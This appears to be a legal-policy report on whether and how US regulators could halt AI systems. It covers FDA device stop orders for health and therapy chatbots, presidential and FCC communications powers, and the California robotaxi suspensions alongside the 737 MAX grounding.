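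Phenformin is also the only drug that a Secretary has removed in this way, according to *The trials and tribulations of the University Group Diabetes Program*, a history of the trial that tested it. In the 1980s Secretary Margaret Heckler declined to use the power against two anti-inflammatory drugs that could cause fatal blood disorders. One of her reasons, according to the Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*, was that the two did not clearly stand out from 12 similar drugs in overall deaths. Anthropic made much the same argument in June 2026 when it tested other companies' models on the reported flaws. The law does not oblige an official to accept this argument, since Corcoran had held that the Secretary could act against phenformin first even if other drugs were as dangerous.

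FDA first suspended a food plant's registration in 2012, after 41 people in 20 states, most of them children, fell ill with Salmonella from peanut butter made by Sunland, a New Mexico processor. Sunland had closed the plant voluntarily and planned to reopen it on Tuesday 27 November, according to HeraldNet's *FDA suspends operations at peanut butter plant*. FDA suspended the registration the day before. As with the weedkiller DCPA, the voluntary halt had left the company free to restart when it chose.

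Carvajal and Fleder (2012), in *In a FSMA First, FDA Suspends a Food Facility's Registration*, describe FDA's evidence against Sunland. When a mixed sample from a batch tested positive, Sunland had retested individual jars and shipped at least some of the batch based on the second result. One shipped batch contained a strain indistinguishable from the one that had made people ill. Carvajal and Fleder note that a suspension needs the Commissioner's personal approval but, unlike a seizure or an injunction, does not need the Justice Department or a court. They expected companies to respond with emergency lawsuits, but Sunland accepted a consent decree. FDA then reinstated its registration, as Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Vacates Suspension Order, Authorizes Sunland Inc. to Restart Operations* (2013) reported in early January. The episode took about six weeks.

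### Why device makers usually act first

FDA rarely orders a device off the market. Medtech Insight's *FDA's Present Authority To Require Post-Market Corrective Action* describes the stop order as a step for companies that have failed to recall a risky device themselves. Most companies do recall it, since a voluntary recall lets them choose the remedy and much of the wording, while refusing can lead to an order, a seizure and bad publicity. Hospitals are also unlikely to keep buying a device after FDA has told them it may kill patients.

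A voluntary recall can still fail to reach patients. In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines, mostly for sleep apnoea, because foam inside them could break down and patients might inhale it. By March 2022 FDA had concluded that many patients still did not know about the recall, and it ordered Philips to notify them under a milder part of the same section. Philips accepted that its machines were medical devices, but a chatbot company might refuse to use FDA's recall process because doing so would come close to admitting that FDA had authority over its product.

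### When software is a device

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar "article" that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the body's structure or function. The word "article" was a problem for the CPSC, but FDA has a stronger case that its statute covers software. In 2016 Congress added section 520(o), which lists the kinds of software function that are not devices, and that list would be unnecessary if software could never be a device.

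Two of the exclusions matter most for chatbots. One covers software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The other covers clinical decision-support software, which gives recommendations to health professionals who can check the reasons behind them. FDA can bring decision-support software back under its authority if the software is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, but only after publishing a proposal and taking comments for at least 30 days. Congress did not extend that procedure to healthy-lifestyle software.

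FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software and wellness products in January 2026. It had previously treated software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation as a device. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically sensible and the software meets the other conditions. The new guidance also gives makers of wearable gadgets more room to call their measurements wellness features. But software that advises patients directly still falls outside the decision-support exclusion, which Congress wrote for professionals.

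Apart from the exclusions, most disputes are about intended use. FDA looks for the company's objective intent, which it can infer from the product's advertising, design and distribution. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes a fitness band, about a feature that estimated blood pressure. Whoop called it a wellness feature, but FDA said that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. In a warning letter, FDA says it thinks the company is breaking the law and asks for a reply, but does not order the company to stop.

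### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their medical records, and the service helps them understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI described it as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, an essay by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile for the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, argues that the disclaimer does not settle whether the product is a medical device. OpenAI knows that people ask its models about symptoms. Martin and Peile reason that if the company builds a health product without guardrails that stop users from seeking a diagnosis, then diagnosis is part of the design, and the design is evidence of intent. They also distinguish the service from a reference site such as WebMD, because its answers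 draw on the user's own records and so look like medical judgements about that person. They add that FDA can claim authority over the product if even one function is for diagnosis.

One reply is that failing to prevent a use is different from intending it. In 1997 a federal trial judge observed that no court had ever found an intended medical use without some claim by the manufacturer. Under FDA's rule on intended use, as amended in 2021, a firm does not intend a new use for an authorized device merely because it knows that doctors use the device that way. OpenAI could not rely on that protection directly, since FDA has not authorized ChatGPT Health as a device, but it could cite the rule as a sign that knowledge alone is weak evidence of intent.

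Another reply is that FDA must look at each function separately. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the agency to do that before assessing any risk, and not to treat the use of generative AI or a clinical setting as decisive. Storing records and drafting questions for a doctor probably fall outside the definition of a device. Telling a user that a changing mole is nothing to worry about looks much more like diagnosis. The Petrie-Flom argument is persuasive for such answers but weaker for the product as a whole, so FDA would do better to confine an order to diagnostic answers.

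Martin and Peile also think FDA should be "obligated" to act, but it is as free as the CPSC to decline. The rule that protects both agencies comes from *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which the Supreme Court would not review FDA's refusal to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection.

### Therapy chatbots and general-purpose models

A chatbot whose maker promises to treat depression is clearly a device. In 2024 FDA cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app that gives patients with depression a fixed programme of exercises, so the agency already accepts that software of this kind can be a treatment. But a company that offers nearly the same conversation as help with stress or loneliness has a good argument that the healthy-lifestyle exclusion applies, even though its users may be just as ill.

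This gives companies a reason to promise less, since those that make no medical claims do not have to apply for FDA authorization. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot that relied mainly on scripted replies, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder partly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting authorized. The law firm Steptoe counts more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices that FDA has authorized, none of them for mental health. According to OpenAI, more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI under the state's medical licensing law over bots that allegedly posed as psychiatrists.

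A companion chatbot that encourages self-harm would easily meet the harm threshold for a stop order, because the section covers death and serious injury. FDA would have to spend most of its effort on showing intended use. Its evidence could include marketing that mentions anxiety or depression, characters that the company itself presents as therapists, or a design that assesses the user's symptoms.

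General-purpose models are further from FDA's reach. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency expects the device maker to evaluate the finished device, including any model it rents from another company. FDA could therefore stop a medical app built on Claude or GPT without having authority over the model itself. It could not act against a model that was dangerous because it helped people break into computers.

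### What a stop order would stop

FDA's stop order is designed for a physical product that moves from a factory to hospitals. For a hosted chatbot, ceasing distribution surely means accepting no new users, but it is unclear whether it also means cutting off existing ones. FDA could argue that the company distributes the software again every time the chatbot answers. The company could reply that cutting off people at home is a recall from individuals, which Congress ruled out.

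FDA probably has the better argument, because switching off a server doesn't remove anything from anyone's home. But the rest of the order would do little for a consumer chatbot, because its instructions to stop using the device go to professionals and facilities, and most people who confide in a chatbot don't go through either. If the software runs on the user's own phone, FDA could halt downloads and have users warned, but the installed copies would keep working. After an informal hearing, FDA can also require a company to repair a device, and an update could count as the repair, as it did for Nest's smoke alarms.

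### What FDA has done about language models

In November 2025, FDA's digital health advisory committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. It considered hypothetical products, beginning with a prescription chatbot to treat depression in adults. The committee advises FDA but cannot authorize devices.

The next month FDA cleared a diabetes app from a small company, UpDoc, but the clearance drew little notice until UpDoc announced it in late June 2026. UpDoc bills the app as the first cleared medical software with language models that talk to patients. Patients discuss their insulin with the app by voice or text. The language model only handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor. FDA reviewed the app in the same category as drug-dose calculators. If the app began giving dangerous advice, a stop order would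 be straightforward because the app is indisputably a device.

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. It proposes judging risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how bad the results of a wrong answer would be. Under this proposal, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an otherwise directive answer less directive. FDA (2026) presented the paper as part of the administration's effort to speed AI medical products to market.

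The paper leaves open which chatbots are devices, as Covington points out. FDA acknowledged that its device oversight may not focus on some or all of the generative tools now spreading through health care. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency's page introducing the paper, also sets aside whether the paper's ideas fit FDA's existing legal authority. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks that FDA may need new powers for the proposals on monitoring products after release, while the proposals on testing before release seem to fit existing law.

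One proposal would let developers of general-purpose models voluntarily file information about their models with FDA, so that device makers could refer to it in their applications. A filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). But it would give the agency a contact at the developer, which could help in an emergency.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that FDA received hundreds of comments by the October deadline and had not developed a policy by early November. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

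### Tobacco and the limits of old statutes

FDA has tried before to regulate a huge, long-established consumer product as a device. In 1996 it claimed authority over cigarettes, arguing that nicotine was a drug and a cigarette was a device for delivering it. The cigarette companies made no medical claims, so FDA relied on what they knew about addiction and how they designed their products, much as Martin and Peile would rely on the design of ChatGPT Health.

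The Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), without deciding whether FDA could prove intent in that way. Justice O'Connor reasoned that if cigarettes were devices, FDA would have to ban them, because it could never find them safe. Yet Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale. She also doubted that Congress would delegate a decision of such economic and political importance so cryptically. Congress gave FDA express authority over tobacco in 2009.

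A stop order against a general-purpose chatbot would face a similar difficulty. If the chatbot is an unauthorized device, its maker has been selling it illegally from the start, and so have competitors whose products answer the same questions. A judge might hesitate to accept that conclusion. FDA could answer that its 2016 software provision is far more explicit than anything it had for cigarettes, and that Congress has passed no laws on the assumption that medical chatbots will stay on the market unreviewed.

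The Court has since turned O'Connor's doubt into the major-questions doctrine. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency claiming an extraordinary power of great economic and political significance needs clear authorization from Congress. The Court has held agencies to this even in emergencies. In 2021 it ended a nationwide pause on evictions that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had imposed during the pandemic under a 1944 public health law. In January 2022 it blocked an emergency OSHA rule that would have required about 84 million workers to get vaccinated or take regular tests. An order against UpDoc's insulin app would not raise a major question, but an order cutting off hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users because some ask about their health almost certainly would.

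*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also weakened FDA's position by ending 40 years of deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Judges can still defer on matters that Congress left to an agency's judgement, and they would probably treat a finding of danger to patients that way, as Corcoran did. So FDA would get the least deference on jurisdiction, where it most needs help in a chatbot case.

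In March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down a 2024 FDA rule that treated as devices the tests that laboratories design and run themselves. Citing *Loper Bright*, the judge reasoned that devices are physical products while a laboratory test is a professional service. FDA did not appeal. A company with a hosted chatbot would also say that it provides a service, but it would have to explain why Congress excluded some software from the definition of a device if the definition never covered software. Some lawyers see a separate problem because states control the licensing of doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported doubts about FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. That objection will become more useful to a health chatbot's maker as the chatbot becomes more capable.

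## Communications law: the President's wartime powers and the FCC

Communications law applies to the wires and radio signals that carry a chatbot's replies, whatever the replies are about, whereas FDA's authority over a chatbot depends on what its maker intends it to do. In war and in some lesser emergencies, communications law lets the President close or take over wire and radio facilities. In peacetime, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio stations and regulates telephone companies, can issue narrower orders.

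The President's power comes from section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, codified at 47 U.S.C. § 606, and writers cite it by either number. Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 is a different provision, which encourages the spread of broadband.

### Radio in any emergency, wires only in war

Title 47 of the U.S. Code covers radio and wire in separate subsections. The distinction matters for AI because data centres connect to the internet mostly over fibre-optic cable, which counts as wire.

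| | Subsection (c) | Subsection (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Radio stations, and some devices that emit radio waves | Facilities and stations for wire communication |
| What the President must proclaim | War, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency; preserving neutrality also suffices | A state or threat of war involving the United States |
| What the President may do | Suspend FCC rules, close the facility, or let a government department use or control it | The same |
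| When the power ends | No date in the subsection | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress decides |

Neither subsection gives the owner notice or a hearing. If the government uses or controls a facility, it must pay just compensation, and an owner who disputes the amount receives 75% of it and can sue for the rest. The section provides no compensation for a facility that the President closes, so its owner would have to argue that the closure was a taking under the Constitution. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a year in prison. The section sets a $5,000 fine for companies, though general sentencing law now allows more.

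Congress's power to end wire control early probably no longer works. The 1941 House committee that wrote it chose a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but do not send to the President. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot change people's legal rights without giving the President a chance to veto the change.

### The wartime orders

The Radio Act of 1912 first gave the President power to close or take over radio stations. On 6 April 1917, the day the United States entered the First World War, Wilson used that power in *Executive Order 2585* (Wilson, 1917) to take over the stations the government needed and close others. The Navy took over 59 stations, according to an editor's note to *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress*. Taking over telephones and telegraphs required a new law, which Congress passed in July 1918. Wilson put every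 telephone and telegraph system under the Postmaster General from midnight on 31 July, but the companies' own managers kept running them.

The 1918 law lapsed, and the 1934 act originally gave the President emergency control of radio only. Three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, President Roosevelt signed Executive Order 8964. It let the Defense Communications Board, made up of officials from the FCC, the armed services and other departments, decide which radio stations the government could use or close. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) described the Board as the agency through which Roosevelt would exercise his powers under section 606(c).

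The same committee recommended adding wires, arguing that the military might need a line "without any delay whatsoever" and that negotiating with several thousand independent telephone companies would take too long. Congress added subsection (d) on 26 January 1942, and Roosevelt (1942) invoked it less than six weeks later in *Executive Order 9089*.

Wartime orders show that section 606(c) has been used, although the Institute for Law & AI wrote that it "has never been utilized". The Heinl Radio Business Letter (1942), a trade newsletter, reprinted a Board order that put all coastal and marine relay radio stations at the Navy's disposal, to use, control or close. The National Archives' *Records of the Board of War Communications*, which uses the Board's later name, records that it directed the closing of stations and facilities during the war. The FCC's ban on amateur radio, which its *Seventh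 Annual Report* (1941) dates to 7 December, is weaker evidence because the Commission did not name the legal power it was using.

The Institute is right in a narrower sense, since no President has used the section against a computer. Its last wartime use was in the Second World War, which Congress treated as ending on 25 July 1947 for the purposes of this section. In 1951 Congress widened subsection (c) to cover "devices" as well as stations, and the argument that section 606(c) could reach a data centre depends on that word.

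### The "internet kill switch"

The section drew little public attention until 2010, when critics called a cybersecurity bill from Senators Lieberman, Collins and Carper an internet kill switch. The bill would have let the President order emergency measures for critical infrastructure. The sponsors replied that the President already had a kill switch. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010) called the 1934 power "nearly unchecked" and noted that the Department of Homeland Security had just told the committee that the President would rely on it, among other powers, in a cyberattack. The sponsors' bill limited emergency measures to 30 days at a time and required the least disruptive means feasible, as well as Congress's approval to continue the measures past 120 days.

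CCIA, the technology trade association, pointed out that the bill would have left the old power in place alongside the new one. Then, on 28 January 2011, the Egyptian government cut off internet access nationwide during mass protests. *Not Like an Egyptian* (2015), a *Texas Law Review* article, treats the shutdown as the setting for the American debate. A few days after the shutdown, the three senators called it "totally wrong" but still planned to reintroduce their bill, according to eWeek's *U.S. Senators Say Cyber-Security Bill Different From Egypt's Web 'Kill Switch'*. Later versions of the bill dropped the explicit emergency power.

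In its report on the bill, the committee thought the President could shut down a network but that "it is not clear that the President could order a lesser action", such as blocking one malicious piece of code (quoted by the law professor David Opderbeck in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*). Ordering an AI provider to tighten its filters or withdraw a single model would be a lesser action of the same kind.

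Roosevelt read his powers more flexibly. His 1942 order allowed the Board to designate "portions" of a wire facility, and to supervise or inspect it as well as close it. On that reading, a department could take control of a data centre, switch off one model and leave everything else running. The government would owe the owner compensation for the period of control, and would need people who knew how to run it.

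A later bill, Rep. Eshoo's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, would have limited the power itself. A shutdown order would have lapsed 48 hours after the President notified Congress unless three-fifths of each chamber approved it, and the government would have had to compensate providers and their customers. The bill did not become law.

### Is a server a "device"?

The Institute for Law & AI suggested that section 606(c) could conceivably let the President close or seize computers and data centres that run AI systems "capable of aiding navigation". It thought this unlikely and doubted that courts would agree. The power would appeal to a government that wanted to act quickly, because subsection (c) requires only a national emergency, which Presidents declare easily.

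The subsection's opening words, in modern units, cover devices that can emit electromagnetic radiation at frequencies from 10 kilohertz to 100 gigahertz. Processors switch billions of times a second and leak radiation in that range, and the FCC's rules class computers as unintentional radiators and limit how much they may leak. On their own, these words cover every server in the country, along with most kitchen appliances.

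The President may close such a device, however, only if it is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". A government lawyer could argue that a model which plans routes for ships or drones is an aid to navigation. But the five-mile threshold suits a signal that an aircraft can follow much better than it suits route-planning software, which works equally well at any distance.

The history supports the second reading. In 1941 the FCC and the Board were already planning how to keep broadcasting stations from serving as beacons for enemy aircraft. The Code's note on the 1951 amendment describes it as covering radio facilities that might help an enemy navigate. In *Executive Order 10312*, Truman (1951) delegated the new power to the FCC so that it could "minimize the use of the electromagnetic radiations" of stations by hostile aircraft and guided missiles during an attack, but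 he expressly gave it no authority over programme content. President Nixon revoked the order in 1969.

A court would probably hold that the device must emit something an aircraft or ship could steer by, which an ordinary server does not. Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide such questions for themselves. The government's claim would also imply a peacetime power over nearly every electronic device, a result the major-questions doctrine is meant to prevent. A data centre might contain a satellite dish or other radio station, and the President could close that station, but the servers would stay online through their cable connections.

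The government would have a better case for closing a transmitter through which a hosted model was steering hostile drones. The transmitter would be a radio station under the subsection's plain words, and closing it would break the model's link to the drones, though the model would keep running.

### Is a data centre a wire facility?

Subsection (d) fits the internet much better. The 1934 act defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures and sounds "by aid of wire, cable, or other like connection", and the definition includes the facilities and services incidental to the transmission. Fibre-optic lines, routers and the exchanges where networks connect easily fit that definition.

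Whether the power covers servers is a harder question. The government would argue that a hosted model receives prompts and delivers replies by cable, and that the definition expressly mentions receiving and delivering communications. The 1941 House committee also noted that companies in other businesses owned thousands of miles of wire, so the power was not limited to telephone companies. The provider would answer that its data centre is where the message begins or ends, and that a newspaper office does not become a wire facility because reporters file stories by telephone. The provider has the better reading of the text, since the definition describes facilities that carry messages, but a judge might be reluctant to overrule the President during an actual war.

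The dispute may not matter much in practice. The President could instead close the lines that serve the servers, which would cut off a data centre as effectively as cutting its electricity. That would also disconnect every other business using the building, and stopping a model hosted in several places would take several closures. The President would first have to proclaim a state or threat of war. Attacks by another country's hackers using a jailbroken model might qualify as a threat of war, but attacks by ordinary criminals, as in Example A, would not, and neither would a companion chatbot that encourages self-harm.

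The President would more naturally use IEEPA, the sanctions statute, against a foreign chatbot. Section 606 does have one advantage over IEEPA in that it contains no exemption for informational materials.

### What the FCC can order by itself

The FCC can act without a war, but its orders reach only people who break communications law or need its permission to operate. Under section 312 of the 1934 act, it can order any person who has violated the act, a licence or an FCC rule to cease and desist. It must first offer a hearing with at least 30 days' notice, or less where safety of life or property is at stake, and it carries the burden of proof. Violations include wire fraud, so an order might reach a company that used its own chatbot to swindle people, but it would not reach a company whose customers did the swindling.

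FCC staff can move faster by letter. On 6 February 2024 they told Lingo Telecom, a Texas company that had carried illegal robocalls, to stop carrying them. If the calls continued after 48 hours, other telephone companies could refuse all of Lingo's traffic. Lingo settled that August for $1 million. The threat worked because a telephone company needs others to connect its calls. An AI provider does not depend in the same way on firms that take instructions from the FCC.

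The FCC regulates hardware through equipment authorization, which most devices that emit radio waves need before anyone can sell them. ARRL's *FCC Issues Citation to Washington Company for Selling, Importing Unauthorized RF Devices* describes a typical case, in which a shop sold an uncertified GPS jammer after its Chinese supplier said it was legal. The FCC also keeps a Covered List of suppliers that Congress or national security agencies consider a risk. It published the first list, with Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, in March 2021, and in November 2022 it stopped authorizing their new equipment, with no end date. In October 2025 it gave itself a way to stop further sales of equipment it had already approved.

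The Covered List can include software, since the FCC added Kaspersky's products in 2022. If a security agency made the necessary finding about a Chinese AI developer, the FCC could refuse to authorize new phones or robots with that developer's model built in. It could not use the list to stop people from visiting the developer's website or downloading the model's weights. It also could not list a toy's chatbot for harming children, because the findings must concern national security.

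The third power lets the FCC revoke the authorization that carriers need to connect international calls. In April 2020 the Commission ordered China Telecom's American subsidiary to explain why it should keep its authorization. It revoked the authorization 18 months later, on 26 October 2021, and gave the company 60 days to stop the services it covered. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in December 2022. The revocation did not affect the company's data-centre and internet businesses because they did not need the authorization.

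### Why AI services fall outside

Telephone companies are common carriers, which the FCC can regulate closely. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 separates them from "information services", which offer a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing, or making available information" over telecommunications. Congress wrote that definition with databases and early online services in mind, but it closely fits a chatbot. Telecommunications means carrying the user's information without changing its form or content, whereas a chatbot generates a new response to the user's prompt.

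The FCC has only limited, indirect authority over information services. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit held that the agency could not stop Comcast from slowing some customers' file-sharing without tying the order to a specific duty in the Communications Act. An order to suspend an AI model would be much further from anything in the act.

In 2015 the FCC classified broadband providers as common carriers on a party-line vote, as a Federalist Society article recounts. It reversed that classification in 2017 and restored it in April 2024. The 2024 order would also have made China Telecom and other Chinese carriers stop providing broadband. In January 2025 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati struck down the order, holding that broadband is an information service.

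Opderbeck had warned that supporters of FCC control over the internet might be giving the President a kill switch. The Cincinnati ruling only partly resolves this concern. The President's power to suspend FCC rules has little effect where the FCC has no rules to suspend, but the power to close "any facility or station for wire communication" does not depend on how the Commission classifies the company that owns it. A broadband network could therefore be open to closure in war even if it is largely free of FCC control in peacetime.

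### The robocall ruling

The FCC has regulated AI output in one area, calls that use AI-generated voices. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received the calls that Lingo carried, in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. On 8 February the FCC announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which bans most calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has consented. The ruling took effect immediately, 18 days after the calls. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million.

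The FCC could move that quickly because it was interpreting a statute that already covered the conduct. The ruling binds callers and placed no new duty on the company whose software cloned the voice. If an AI model placed calls itself, whoever set it calling would need consent. The ruling has been less secure since June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial judges hearing private lawsuits need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 act. Most judges would probably still agree with the Commission, because "artificial" is a natural word for a cloned voice.

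President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the FCC chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard would not let the Commission stop a model. It would also face the information-service problem, because the D.C. Circuit held in 2019 that the FCC could not issue a blanket ban on state broadband rules in an area where it had given up its own authority to regulate.

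## Vehicles and aircraft: suspending Cruise's robotaxis and grounding the 737 MAX

Transport regulators can withdraw permission in a day, whereas the FCC took 18 months to revoke China Telecom's authorization. Two of their best-known emergency orders stopped machines that depended on software. In October 2023 California ordered the robotaxi company Cruise to take its driverless cars off the state's roads. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes in which flight-control software had forced the aircraft's nose down.

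### The Cruise suspension

*Order to Adopt*, the testing rules of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), prohibits running a car in autonomous mode on public roads except as state law and the department's rules allow. Suspending a company's permit restores that ban, so the company breaks the law if it operates one there.

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, won approval from California's utilities commission in August 2023 to carry paying passengers around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit. It negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet instead, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

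At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian on a crossing and fled. The pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order (California DMV, 2023), the video officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention the second movement. The DMV learned of that movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing, with immediate effect. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the whole video but a poor internet connection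 had probably interrupted it. The firm also found that the employees had not described the dragging aloud.

California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four grounds: the department found the cars unsafe for public operation, considered immediate suspension necessary for the safety of people on the road, found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and found that the company's acts or omissions made its testing an unreasonable risk. The last two grounds mattered because the safety finding came from a single crash that a human driver had started. That crash happened under the service permit, so the department had to infer that the test cars might behave the same way. The inference was reasonable because one company made all the cars and their software was closely related.

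Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing, but a request would not pause the suspension. It could still test cars with a safety driver. The order had no end date, and to get the suspension lifted, Cruise had to show the department that it had corrected the deficiencies. Cruise also paused its driverless cars in other states, where California's order had no force. It never regained its California driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

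The suspension took effect the day the DMV signed it, 22 days after the crash. Because Cruise operated under a permit, the DMV could act quickly once it decided to suspend, but it had depended on Cruise to learn what had happened.

### Why the federal recall came second

In November 2023, when its driverless cars were already off the road, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and updated it so that a car would remain stopped after certain kinds of crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency, oversees such recalls.

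NHTSA has no general power to order an unsafe car off the road immediately. Before it can order a recall, it must investigate, make an initial decision that a safety defect exists, and let the manufacturer present evidence and arguments. The manufacturer can then fight the order in court. Most companies recall voluntarily, partly because the law requires them to report a safety defect soon after they identify one. Those that refuse can delay a recall for a long time. NHTSA began investigating ARC Automotive's airbag inflators in 2015, after reports that they could explode, and in 2023 it asked the company to recall tens of millions of them. ARC refused, and at the end of 2024 NHTSA had still not made a final decision. The Obama administration asked Congress in 2014 to give the agency an imminent-hazard power, but Congress did not grant it.

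NHTSA treats software as part of a vehicle's equipment, so it has jurisdiction over a driving system. It would be concerned with a general-purpose chatbot on a car's dashboard only if the chatbot made the car unsafe, for instance by distracting the driver or operating the controls.

A recall also does not necessarily take cars off the road, because owners can usually keep driving until they get the repair. California's rules fill part of this gap. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, in the version in force when the DMV suspended Cruise, an open NHTSA recall of a car's automated driving system is a ground for immediately suspending the permit, but only for the cars the recall covers.

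The state has also acted without waiting for a recall. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The software had mistaken a tiny rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location. The DMV quickly withdrew the company's driverless permit. In the later federal recall, which covered three cars, regulators accepted a fix that Pony.ai had already made.

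### The freeway order against Waymo

Since 28 April 2026 the California DMV has had milder options. It can reduce a company's fleet, limit its hours, keep its cars off certain kinds of road or require a person on board. It can impose these restrictions immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". The rules define this as an operating condition that has a substantial likelihood of causing severe injury if the cars keep running before officials can finish investigating. The test resembles the one in pesticide law, except that the DMV considers the time needed for an investigation instead of a hearing. Under the new deployment rules, the company has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force meanwhile.

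The DMV used the new power against Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company. Waymo had stopped its freeway rides in May after its cars drove into construction zones. It filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles, and the rides resumed in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction closure on a Bay Area freeway. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The cars kept running on ordinary streets, where they make more than half a million passenger trips a week.

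Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. The company also stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Associated Press, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, ABC News, 2026). It kept testing on freeways with trained people behind the wheel. The restriction will last until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem.

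These two cases suggest, but can't establish, that officials act sooner when they can issue a narrower order. In August 2023, the department's only formal option was to shut down Cruise's service, so it negotiated a smaller fleet and took no action on the permits until someone was badly hurt. Waymo received a formal order five days after the second incident, before anyone was hurt. An agency that could order an AI provider to switch off one capability might likewise act sooner than one that could only close the whole service.

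The 2026 rules also let local emergency officials send a robotaxi company an electronic message marking an area its cars must leave or avoid. The company must direct its fleet accordingly within two minutes. During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one of those calls was on hold for 53 minutes. The two-minute rule works only because the company has to set up a channel for the messages in advance. An emergency order to an AI company would need a similar arrangement if the harm were spreading by the minute.

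### Grounding the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Boeing had fitted the aircraft with a program called MCAS, which automatically lowered the nose to compensate for the effects of larger engines. On 7 November the FAA warned in an emergency directive that faulty sensor readings could make the system force the plane into a dive, according to Business Jet Traveler. The FAA changed the instructions to pilots but let the planes keep flying.

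An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. The FAA at first kept saying the aircraft was safe while dozens of countries grounded it, as Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reported. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. Boeing recommended the grounding that day, so the agency did not have to overcome the manufacturer's resistance.

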